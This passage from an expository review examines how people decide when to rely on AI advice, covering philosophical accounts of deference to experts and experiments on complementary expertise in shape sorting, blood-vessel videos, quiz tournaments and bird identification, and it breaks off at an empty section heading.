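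Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured it from behaviour. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, and still found no consensus among the rest. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so the measures have rarely been used with people who have their own expertise to weigh against the AI's.

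Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can lose accuracy when deciding whether to follow an AI. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same clues and can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. If the kind of photograph is the only clue, that decision-maker scores 90% with the complementary AI. The person who ignores the AI and the person who tosses a coin both score 70%, 20 points less. The one who ignores the AI follows it too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The coin-tosser follows it in half of all disagreements, as often as the rational decision-maker does, but often on the wrong photographs, which they call *discrimination loss*. The coin-tosser needs to learn that the AI is good at mushrooms and bad at birds, so encouraging her to trust it more would not help.

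### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Even if the person follows the best policy for each kind of photograph, accepting the AI's names for mushrooms and keeping her own for birds, she will get a few wrong. She gives up a correct name for two or three mushrooms and keeps a wrong one for two or three birds that the AI named correctly. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether she relied on the AI appropriately. *Outcome-graded reliance* is appropriate if she accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and rejects it when it is wrong. *Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate if she accepts the AI's answer when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. She made about five mistakes by the outcome standard and none by the strategy standard.

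Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard. They imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, though no one could have told the two apart. Or suppose a person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. If she is unsure and follows the AI, she has acted sensibly even if this turns out to be its one error in 100,000.

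Guo and colleagues found in published experiments that counting outcomes can also point to the wrong remedy. Most teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow it more. But when researchers sort the errors by outcome, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people rely on the AI too much.

This can happen with the one-sided AI. Suppose the person follows it on 22 of the 27 photographs that only it gets right, and on 6 of the 7 that only she gets right. She scores 86%, with 6 cases of overreliance and 5 of underreliance, but would have scored 90% by following it every time.

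It is unclear whose expectation the strategy standard should use. If it uses the person's own, someone who wrongly believes she is an expert on mushrooms relies appropriately when she ignores the complementary AI, even though she scores 70% instead of 90%. Fok and Weld acknowledge that poor estimates of relative accuracy can lower the team's performance. If the standard uses the true accuracies instead, it may require her to act on figures she cannot know. Researchers can estimate those figures only by counting outcomes.

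Whether she is right to defer also depends on which clues she uses. Fok and Weld describe several possibilities. She might consider only how often each party has been right in the past, but then the team can't outperform its better member. She might also use features of the case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or she might use the AI's answer itself. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm, she can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones. A strategy can be reasonable given the clues she considered but still poor because she missed an obvious one.

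A fair test would compare her performance with what someone could achieve if they had the clues on her screen and knew how accurate each party is, which is roughly Guo and colleagues' benchmark. In the example, the test would compare her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance with 90%. If an experimenter has given her no way to learn the AI's strengths, they can then attribute a shortfall to the missing information rather than to her judgment.

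### Explanations that let a person check

People would have less need to estimate an AI's accuracy if its explanations let them check its answers. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve a team's decisions only to the extent that they allow this checking. In their main example, a person has to say whether there is a way through a maze, and the AI answers "yes". Without an explanation, she must either accept the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She then needs to solve only the mazes on which the AI's path fails, so the team can do better than either member alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

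The maze example works because a path out is much easier to check than to find. A valid path shows that there is a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A small change in the question can remove the advantage. If a person has to say which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that seeing a path to the AI's chosen exit will help little, because the person would still have to find the other two paths to compare them. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

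Many explanations show which parts of the input influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks convincing even though the label is wrong. When the explanation is bad but the answer is right, the person may reject good advice. No explanation could settle some questions in advance, such as whether a defendant will offend again.

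Published results are consistent with the claim that explanations help when they let a person check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanations allowed checking, the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough without the explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, which weakens this support. Classifying them before running the experiments would be more convincing.

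A more serious objection is that an explanation can improve a decision without verifying the answer, by changing how accurate the person expects the AI to be. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. The highlight doesn't show a doctor whether the patient has cancer, but it gives her good reason to discount the AI's opinion. Over many cases, she might also learn from explanations which kinds of scan the AI handles badly. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may have this longer-term benefit, and limit their claim to single decisions. They also argue that explanations rarely expose errors so clearly.

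Checking an AI's answer also requires some knowledge of the task. Karim could check the AI's label for the false chanterelle because he knew what its gills should look like, but Olga could not. A person who needs the AI's help because she lacks a skill may be unable to judge its explanation for the same reason. Complementary expertise is easiest to use safely on problems like the maze, where she can check a solution that she couldn't have found. On other problems she has to judge how reliable the AI is instead of checking its answer.

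### How can a novice recognise an expert?

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can do this. Plato's Socrates wondered whether a layman could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has to decide which to believe. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. A novice has no opinions in the expert's field, or none that she trusts enough to use.
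2. She therefore can't test the expert's answers against her own.
3. The expert's arguments rest largely on claims from the same field. She can't judge whether these claims are true or how well they support the conclusion.
4. So she doesn't have the expert's reasons for believing the answer.
5. Her reliance on the expert is therefore blind.

The philosopher John Hardwig accepted the conclusion, although he thought that people could still gain knowledge in this way. Goldman rejects the last step, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for an answer may still have good reasons to think that the expert has them. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' performance in argument, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

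Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but they seem to face the same difficulty, since a novice would need to know the right answers to score an expert's past ones. He replies that a question a novice can't answer now may be easy for her later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. A person who can't repair an air conditioner can still see whether it works after someone else repairs it. If someone repeatedly gets such things right, and there are too many possible answers for luck to be likely, a novice can conclude that this person is an expert without becoming one herself.

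The feedback in the standard experiment gives participants this sort of track record. An AI can have a much longer record than most human experts, since its developer can test it on thousands of cases with known answers. But the record is evidence only about the version tested and the kinds of cases it was tested on. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want reports on human-AI teams to cover how stable the teams' performance is when the AI system changes.

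Agreement between advisers is harder to interpret. Suppose a mushroom is as likely to be edible as poisonous, and an AI correctly identifies 90% of each kind. If the AI calls the mushroom edible, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is. If a second AI of the same accuracy agrees, and makes its errors independently of the first, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But if the second AI always repeats the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1. Goldman makes this point about a guru and his followers, and shows that it also holds for a follower who only sometimes repeats the guru, provided he does so equally often whether the guru is right or wrong. Two AI systems trained on the same labelled photographs could likewise share mistakes, so their agreement may add little evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate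 assumption.

Goldman is cautious about judging experts by how well they argue. If one expert in a debate keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to his own, that is some evidence that he knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because people can acquire polish without expertise. The same warning applies to AI systems that produce fluent text on any subject.

Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A person consulting an AI can similarly ask who built it and what they gain if she follows its advice.

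*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* contrasts this approach of assessing the experts' reliability with assessing the disputed issue oneself. It describes self-assessment as extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them a significant edge, but it is also sceptical that novices can solve the novice/expert problem. The person in the example has an easier task than Goldman's novice because she has only one adviser and doesn't need to choose between two. She also has answers of her own, which are right half the time on mushrooms, so to apply the deference rule she only has to establish that the AI is right more often than that.

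### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

A person who has good evidence that an AI is better than she is at identifying mushrooms still has to decide what to do with her own opinion about the next one. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons. Lackey (2018) explains this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before rejecting it. On this view, the person remembers her own reasons but no longer weighs them against what the authority tells her. Similarly, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket.

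The main argument for this view concerns track records, and has three premises:

1. The authority is right more often than I am on some range of questions.
2. I have no other relevant information about which of us is right in a given case.
3. If I give the authority's view extra weight but still sometimes overrule it, I make as many mistakes as the authority when I follow it, and more when I don't.

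It follows that I do best by always following the authority. On the mushrooms, for example, the person scores 90% if she always follows the complementary AI, but 82% if she overrules it in a random fifth of their disagreements.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights, one of them green, will flash. When green flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose it and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are otherwise random.

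Lackey objects that letting an expert's word replace one's own evidence would make it rational to believe almost anything. A cult member may sincerely judge that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the cult's leaders, because the cult has shaped the beliefs she judges with. Deferring in this way also leaves a person no way to reject an outrageous claim. If she regards her pastor as a moral authority and he says that women are morally inferior to men, his word replaces all her evidence to the contrary. Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows.

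A defender of Zagzebski could reply that an outrageous claim shows that the speaker is not an authority. But the listener can recognize the claim as outrageous only by using the reasons that the authority was supposed to replace.

Much of the disagreement is about the second premise, that she has no other relevant information. Mushrooms that only the AI gets right are nine times as common as mushrooms that only she gets right. For overruling the AI to make her more accurate, she needs a clue that is more than nine times as likely to appear when only she is right as when only the AI is right. Recognising a species she has picked every autumn since childhood may well be such a clue, but a vague feeling of confidence is unlikely to be. So Lackey is right that a person should keep her own reasons available, but when the AI is much more accurate, few of them should change her answer.

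The skin-cancer study supports both sides, since the novices had some evidence worth keeping but would still have done better by copying the AI in every case.

### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

Zagzebski and Lackey wrote about human authorities. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange asks whether an AI could be an epistemic authority, meaning a source that is in a substantially better position to know and whose judgment therefore deserves special weight.

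Whether it is right to defer to an AI depends partly on how one defines an authority. On some accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgments, which would exclude many or all present AI systems. On functional accounts, being a superior source of knowledge is enough. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a functional account of expertise that defines an expert as someone who can help laypeople cognitively. Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs.

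Someone who holds such an account is unlikely to be persuaded, since she can say that people use an AI as they use a thermometer, which also does its task better than they can. But she still has to decide whether the AI's answer should replace her own estimate or be weighed alongside it, so the practical question doesn't depend on whether the AI is called an "authority".

Lange thinks the case for replacement looks especially strong for AI, because some systems are very accurate in a narrow field and don't get tired. He nevertheless rejects it, and argues that familiar objections to deferring in this way become more serious:

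- Because the AI has a good record and an opaque way of working, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know.
- Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves or break the rules of their field, and so give signs that something is wrong. Lange argues that AI systems lack such clear signs, so that people may not notice when they are relying on a bad source.
- A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons about the patient at all.

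The claim about missing signs is too sweeping, because some systems report their confidence and a person can catch an AI in a contradiction. The usefulness of such signs depends on how well they track the AI's errors.

Lange's alternative is that a person should treat the AI's output as one reason among others. By default she defers to an AI with an established advantage, but she withholds or revisits her deference in four situations:

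- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- She has independent evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

He argues that this keeps people's skills from declining and gives them a reason other than ethics to oversee the AI. Both advantages concern how people will judge later cases or catch errors, and neither shows that weighing gives a more accurate answer in the present case.

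In ordinary cases, Lange's proposal comes close to the view he rejects, since a person defers unless one of the exceptions applies. The exceptions are sensible, but to use them she must know what the AI has taken into account. This is easier when the AI lacks information than when she lacks skill. A doctor who has talked to the patient can know that an AI reading only the X-ray had no access to the conversation. A person looking at the same mushroom photograph as the AI usually has no such evidence, and the AI has probably already used whatever makes her think the gills look wrong.

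Even if she has extra evidence, she may give it the wrong weight. In the house-price experiment, even people who had photographs that the AI lacked moved away from AI estimates that were closer to the truth.

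## Do people follow the AI more where it knows what they do not?

To follow the deference rule, people have to discover what the AI is good at and then act on that knowledge, and they can fail at either step. Zhang, Lee and Carter tested both steps together by varying how much the AI's expertise overlapped with the participant's.

### Invented shapes

In the first study in *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, participants sorted shapes into categories with an AI's help. The AI's strengths ranged from the same shapes the participant was good at to exactly those the participant was not good at. In each round, participants made a guess, received the AI's advice, made a final decision and got feedback.

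Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, later made unfamiliar shapes following the same design. The shapes are closed figures with curved edges, and their category depends on a combination of features, such as whether the border and the filling have the same pattern of dots or dashes. Colour, angles and edge length vary at random, regardless of category, which makes the rule harder to learn.

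If the experiment used real mushrooms, some participants would already know them well, and the AI's knowledge would overlap with theirs instead of complementing it. Nobody can know an invented category of shapes before the experiment, so using one lets the experimenter control what a participant is able to name. But participants have only minutes to become experts in these shapes, and a radiologist with twenty years of practice may be much less willing to drop her first answer.

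Participants could tell where the AI was an expert, and they relied on it more and performed better as its complementary expertise increased. Toyota Research Institute describes this as people calibrating their reliance within a single task, which is harder than judging whether an AI is good in general.

The improvement in performance matters as much as the increase in reliance. In the bird and mushroom example, someone who follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, whatever the photograph shows, scores 70% with either assistant, however large that share is. If the AI's overall accuracy is the same at every level of complementarity, people can gain from a more complementary AI only by following it on the right items.

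Feedback complicates the result because participants can learn the shapes from it, as well as the AI's strengths. Pareek and colleagues left feedback out of their own experiment for this reason. Participants who have learned a category will agree with the AI's correct labels without relying on them, so a rise in raw agreement could partly reflect learning. The first guess in each round guards against mistaking this learning for reliance.

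The summaries by the authors and their institute give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they support the claim that people respond to complementary expertise without showing how close people come to the best policy. In the example, that policy would score 90% on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

### Why trust need not rise with reliance

When participants relied on the AI more, they did not always report trusting it more. This could happen for several ordinary reasons, although it seems odd if reliance is simply acting on trust.

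Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the AI as a whole. The complementary AI and the overlapping AI in the example are both right about 70 of the 100 photographs, so a careful person should rate them as equally competent and dependable. She should still follow the complementary AI on mushrooms much more often than the overlapping one. On this explanation, her trust and her reliance are both correct, and they differ because she rates each AI on all 100 photographs but decides whether to follow it on the photograph in front of her.

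A complementary AI may also make more mistakes that she can recognize. It misnames 25 birds, the subject she knows, compared with 5 for the overlapping AI. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when they noticed that it forecast better than a person. She might likewise lose trust in an AI that calls a robin a crow, but keep using it for mushrooms because she has nothing better.

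A different reading of the shape study counts against this second explanation. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, describe both trust and reliance measures as better under perfect complementarity. They infer that people disregarded the AI's mistakes on items they knew well. The two accounts can both be right, since trust may have been higher at perfect complementarity without rising steadily as complementarity increased. But if obvious mistakes had been the main cause of the gap, trust should have been lowest where the AI made the most of them.

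Reliance also depends on how good the person's own answer is, which a question about the AI does not cover. Two people with the same opinion of an AI may rely on it very differently because one of them knows the subject. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of quiz players described below, teams that had no answer of their own or little confidence in it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73.4% of these cases. Like Olga with her mushroom, they didn't need to think highly of the AI to do this.

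The timing of the measurements may add to the gap. Pareek and colleagues recorded agreement on every item but asked their trust questions only once per phase, so participants had to condense many experiences into one rating. They also treat agreement on unfamiliar items as a sign of trust, reasoning that a participant who cannot know the answer has no other basis for accepting it. This is a sensible way to detect deference, but as a measure of trust it would wrongly count someone who accepts an answer she doubts as trusting the AI.

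Asking people how much they trust the AI on each kind of item would help to decide between these explanations. If their trust in the AI on mushrooms rose along with their reliance on it for mushrooms, the general wording of the questionnaire would be the explanation. If trust still lagged behind reliance, people's low opinion of their own answers would be a more likely reason.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an AI should communicate its expertise better so that people trust it the right amount, and their second study therefore varied the wording of the AI's explanations. The recommendation makes sense if it means telling people which shapes the AI is good at. Raising trust in general could do harm. If the person in the example trusted the complementary AI enough to follow it on birds too, her score would fall from 90% to 70%.

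### Three assistants that are right equally often

Inkpen and colleagues recruited 58 players of the online game Stall Catchers, from beginners to experts, aged 18 to 82. In the game, volunteers watch short videos of blood vessels in the brains of mice and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Their answers contribute to research on Alzheimer's disease.

Each player judged 140 videos, half of them showing stalled vessels, in four stages:

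1. 20 videos alone, with the correct answer shown after each
2. 40 videos alone, without feedback
3. 40 videos with an AI's recommendation, with feedback
4. 40 videos with an AI's recommendation, without feedback.

The relevant comparison is between the second and fourth stages. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on exactly 30 of the 40 videos in each of the last two stages. One version made equally many errors on flowing and stalled vessels, another was strong on flowing vessels but missed many stalls, and the third was strong on stalls but raised many false alarms.

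Players working alone recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The AI that was strong on stalled vessels therefore complemented the players, while the AI that was strong on flowing vessels had the same strength as they did.

| Version of the AI | AI right on flowing | AI right on stalled | Players right on flowing, alone and with AI | Players right on stalled, alone and with AI |
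|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 75%, then 79% | 57%, then 66% |
| Strong on flow | 95% | 55% | 75%, then 84% | 56%, then 60% |
| Strong on stalls | 55% | 95% | 77%, then 81% | 59%, then 72% |

Players' overall accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, and the three versions of the AI did not differ significantly in how much they helped. But the version that was strong on stalls raised accuracy on stalled vessels by 13 points, while the version that was strong on flow raised accuracy on flowing vessels by 9 points.

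The players evidently followed the AI selectively. Suppose those with the AI that was strong on stalls had accepted its answer in a fixed share of all disagreements. That share would have had to be 36% to raise their accuracy on stalled vessels from 59% to 72%. On flowing vessels, where the AI was right only 55% of the time, accepting its answer at the same rate would have lowered their accuracy from 77% to about 69%, but their actual accuracy was 81%.

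Practice could also explain the pattern, since the third stage gave players 40 more videos with the correct answers, and no group went through that stage without an AI. Inkpen and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between the first two stages or between the last two, which suggests that learning was slow. Practice would have had to add about 9 points on both kinds of video to produce the pattern without any selective reliance.

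The experiment cannot show how often the AI's recommendation changed players' answers. The recommendation was already on the screen when they answered, so nobody knows what each player would have said about the video without it.

### Beginners, middling players and experts

Inkpen and colleagues also divided the players by their accuracy in the second stage.

| Players | Number | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
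|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Mid-performers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

The low performers were close to guessing. They gained the most, and 15 of the 16 improved, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time. Their 16-point gain is what they would have got by accepting its answer in two thirds of disagreements. So they often followed the AI where it knew what they did not, but less often than they would have under the deference rule. The version of the AI made no significant difference to them, presumably because people who are nearly guessing have little strength for an AI to complement.

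Grouping people by one score risks mistaking luck for skill. Some of the low performers may have had a bad run in the second stage and would have improved later without help. But their accuracy in the first stage was 53%, almost the same as in the second, so luck probably explains little of the gain.

The mid-performers were almost as accurate as the AI, and its effect on them varied the most. Twenty improved, two stayed level and eleven got worse. The type of error the AI made mattered for this group. With the AI that was strong on stalls, their accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, and six of the eight players beat the AI's 75%. With each of the other two versions, the average gain was about 4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Two of 12 players beat the balanced AI, and five of 13 beat the one strong on flow.

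This is direct evidence that complementary errors can help when accuracy is equal, but it comes from eight people. Among mid-performers, the difference between the three versions was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043).

The high performers scored 88% with or without help from an AI that was right 75% of the time, so they must have rejected most of its mistakes. The study had only nine high performers, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Other findings on skilled users are mixed. Gomez and colleagues cite work by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which experienced staff overrode erroneous recommendations even when this took extra effort. They also cite a study by Suresh and colleagues in which people who were good at a task and capable of noticing that the AI might be wrong followed its incorrect advice anyway.

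### When the kind of case is not visible

In the bird and mushroom example, the person can see that a photograph shows a mushroom before she decides whom to follow. The blood-vessel task is different because Stall Catchers players are trying to work out whether a vessel is stalled, so they cannot use the answer to decide when to consult the AI that is good at stalls.

She can use the AI's answer as a clue instead. The AI that was strong on stalls called 12 of the 40 vessels flowing and was right about 11 of them. It called the other 28 stalled and was right about 19. She can therefore almost always safely accept its answer when it calls a vessel flowing, but she has reason to check the vessels it calls stalled.

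The second look may not improve on the complementary AI's accuracy. Suppose a player is as accurate as the average for all players working alone (75% on flowing vessels and 57% on stalled ones), her errors are independent of the AI's within each kind of video, and she has no sense of how sure she is. When the AI labels a vessel stalled and she thinks it is flowing, the AI is still slightly more likely to be right, because she misses so many stalls. Her best policy is therefore always to follow the AI, which gives her 75% accuracy. Under the same assumptions, she could reach about 76% with the AI that shares her strength, so the complementary AI has no advantage.

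Someone who always chose correctly between their own verdict and the AI's would do better with the complementary AI, at about 93% compared with about 90%. To gain any of that advantage, players also need to know when they are seeing flow clearly. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that players could more easily reject a false report of a stall because people are better at recognising flowing vessels. The 80% reached by the mid-performers fits this account, though the group was so small that luck may have contributed.

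An AI can therefore complement a person's skills in a way she cannot use. If their relative skill depends on something she can see, such as whether the case is a bird or a mushroom, she can decide whom to follow before forming any opinion about the species. When it depends instead on the correct answer, such as "flowing" or "stalled", the difference helps her only if how certain she feels about the individual case is informative.

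The researchers set the AI's accuracy in advance, so the limits of 2022 image-recognition software did not affect these results. The same is true of the shape study. The participants' expectations may become outdated, however, because people who use capable AI systems every day could start an experiment more willing to follow the AI, or quicker to notice where it fails.

### People who cannot judge the label

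Gomez and colleagues studied a case of one-sided complementarity, in which the person has almost no relevant knowledge. They use the term "knowledge imbalance" when the AI alone is substantially more accurate than the person alone.

Laypeople in their experiment identified birds from photographs. The researchers chose uncommon species and avoided names that describe the bird's appearance. A participant told that a picture shows a red-winged blackbird can check whether the wings are red, but most unfamiliar names can't be checked this way. Like Olga, participants therefore had no way to test the label.

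Under the deference rule, someone who knows that the AI is far more accurate should simply accept every label. Gomez and colleagues see a drawback in this, because the person may do well but lose her say in the decision and think poorly of working with the AI. They compared three ways of working together that involved people to different degrees. In the conventional arrangement, the participant looked at the picture and then asked for the AI's recommendation. In a more involved arrangement, she gave the AI information to use, such as features of the bird that she could see without knowing its species.

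People who helped generate the recommendation were more willing to agree with it, and they viewed both the AI and the collaboration more positively. Participants in the conventional arrangement were therefore not accepting everything, since their agreement could not otherwise have increased. Ignorance of a subject does not by itself make people defer completely, as the low performers in Stall Catchers also showed.

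It is harder to say whether the extra agreement was justified. A person who has described the bird's beak and colouring knows that the AI has taken them into account, so she no longer has reason to suspect that it overlooked something she saw, which would be a good reason not to defer to it. But she may also accept the label because it feels partly her own, and it would feel just as much her own if it were wrong. If the AI is much more accurate than she is, agreeing with it more often will still raise her accuracy on average, but it won't make her better at telling which labels to doubt.

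The finding also limits what one can infer from a high rate of agreement. Reliance rose in the shape study because the AI's expertise changed relative to the participant's, but agreement rose here because participants worked with the AI differently, while still knowing just as little about the birds.

### Muting an AI and still reading its answers

In the studies so far, people saw an AI's answer before deciding whether to rely on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* compares this with delegation, in which people let an AI act before they know its answer. The researchers ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16, which they knew only by nickname.

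Teams delegated to AIs in the "tossup" questions, in which a moderator read clues that gradually became easier. Any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. A team gained 10 points for a correct answer, but if it interrupted with a wrong one, it lost 5 points and could no longer answer that question. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game. In one game, after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

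A muted agent could still offer suggestions in the "bonus" questions. The team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final decision. The researchers recorded 387 decisions about muting and 1,440 about adopting an answer.

It makes sense to separate a team's willingness to let an AI play from its willingness to take the AI's advice, because the same AI can be a bad player and a good adviser. The team can reject a wrong suggestion before it loses any points, but it can't stop a wrong interruption in time. It is therefore consistent for a team to mute an AI and later adopt its answers, and a single question about how much the team trusts the AI would not capture this difference.

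Teams chose which agents to mute largely by recent accuracy, but also by topic. They muted agents up to 30% more on subjects where the agents did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. The researchers estimated how the teams would have done without muting and found that muting helped eight of the nine. Those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how each agent would perform. The ninth, a strong team, muted its agents too readily.

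People were much worse at the timing. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early mutings came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a 20-question game. The benchmark is strict, since nobody can predict a run of wrong answers, but late muting also means that teams mostly left a failing agent unmuted for too long.

In the bonus questions, the balance of errors was reversed. The study reports a 3.9% rate of underreliance, in which a team with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from an AI, and a 1.7% rate of overreliance, in which a team gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. One possible explanation for both results is that people tend to leave things as they are. An agent stays active until someone mutes it, and a team's own answer stands until someone proposes to change it.

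### Recognising an answer one could not produce

The bonus questions show most clearly what people do when an AI has knowledge they lack, because the researchers recorded the team's first answer.

| Bonus questions | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.6% |
| The team's first answer or at least one agent | 81.2% |
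| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final score is slightly higher than the share of questions on which anyone had started with the right answer. Always choosing the right answer when someone had it would produce a score equal to that share, and the novices in the skin-cancer study fell far short of this. Teams lost some points by choosing badly, but made up for them by working out answers that neither they nor the agents had given at first.

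The players contributed few answers of their own. Only 3.6% of questions had a correct first answer from the team but not from either agent, while 38.4% had one from at least one agent but not from the team. Expertise was close to one-sided in this respect, even though the organisers had chosen questions on which people and AI systems should have different weaknesses. The players mainly contributed judgment about which agent to believe. They would have scored about 59% by picking an agent at random.

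This was probably not pure deference. A player who cannot recall a composer's name may recognise it on seeing it, and can then check it against the clues. An observer who coded the teams' discussions attributed 35% of their revisions to the players' own knowledge, and these were right 92.4% of the time. The largest group, 54.8%, rested on agreement between the two agents. Many quiz answers, like solutions to the maze, are therefore easier to check than to find, but this is not true of the uncommon birds or of most diagnoses.

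Teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one of them was right. Teams did worst when an agent with overlapping expertise repeated their own mistake, which made the agent with complementary expertise easier to dismiss. In 64.5% of these cases, the team failed to adopt the correct answer that the other agent offered.

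Teams also became better at choosing between agents that disagreed, and their share of correct choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The researchers take this as proof that the players were not deferring blindly, which would have produced about 50%. The later figure supports this, but the early one is well below 50%, so part of the rise may be a recovery from an unlucky start.

The study observed players in competition without assigning them to conditions, so it cannot establish what caused them to switch. Its accuracy figures also depend on the AI used much more than those from the shape or blood-vessel experiments do. Participants in an open competition built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. With stronger agents, the 3.6% of questions that only the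 players could answer would probably shrink further, and players would have fewer disagreements to settle. Muting would also help less often, since it helps when agents interrupt with wrong answers. The tendencies to act on an agent's recent record and to hold on to a mistake that someone else shares belong to the players, and are likely to persist with newer models.

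## Do an AI's errors in one domain change how far people rely on it in another?

The complementary AI in the example names 90% of the mushrooms correctly but only 50% of the birds. To benefit from it, the person has to keep accepting its mushroom labels even after seeing it mistake a robin for a crow. Dividing work by expertise therefore assumes that she can judge the AI separately on each kind of case. If its mistakes with birds led her to ignore it on mushrooms as well, she would score 70%, the same as without it.

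In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) use the term "choice independence" for the assumption that an AI's errors in one domain don't change how far people rely on it in another. They tested this assumption in an experiment with 611 people. They point out that developers depend on it when they improve an AI where its users are weak and accept more errors where its users are strong. This approach makes sense only if the errors don't put people off using the AI where they need it.

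### When it is right to ignore the other domain

Choice independence means that how well an AI does one task should not affect whether a person gives it an unrelated task. Erlei and colleagues give the example of a physician whose diagnostic model is useful for allergies and flu but less reliable for rare conditions such as epilepsy. Its record on epilepsy shouldn't stop her from using it for flu.

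The idea comes from the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Suppose someone prefers gamble X to gamble Y, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets the gamble she chose or a third gamble, Z. Her choice matters only if the toss doesn't give her Z, so Z should not change it. Erlei and colleagues treat a person's own forecast and an AI's forecast as two such gambles. They admit the comparison is imperfect, partly because people have some control over their own accuracy. Also, the odds of the gambles are known, while a person deciding whether to use an AI has to estimate its accuracy.

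Choice independence therefore holds only if task B carries no information about task A. Suppose the person tries a new identification app. She believes that half of such apps are well made and name 90% of birds and 90% of mushrooms correctly, while the other half name only 50% of each. Before seeing any answers, she expects this one to be right on 70% of mushrooms. If it misnames the first bird, the chance that it is well made falls from one half to one sixth, and she should expect it to be right on only 57% of mushrooms.

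Now suppose she has already seen the app name 18 of 20 mushrooms correctly. The same mistake with a bird then lowers her estimate of its accuracy on mushrooms by about a tenth of a percentage point, from just under 90%. If the app kept misnaming birds, she should start to suspect that it is good only at mushrooms. So whether she is right to ignore its mistakes with birds depends on how much she already knows about its accuracy on mushrooms.

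### Two crops and one AI

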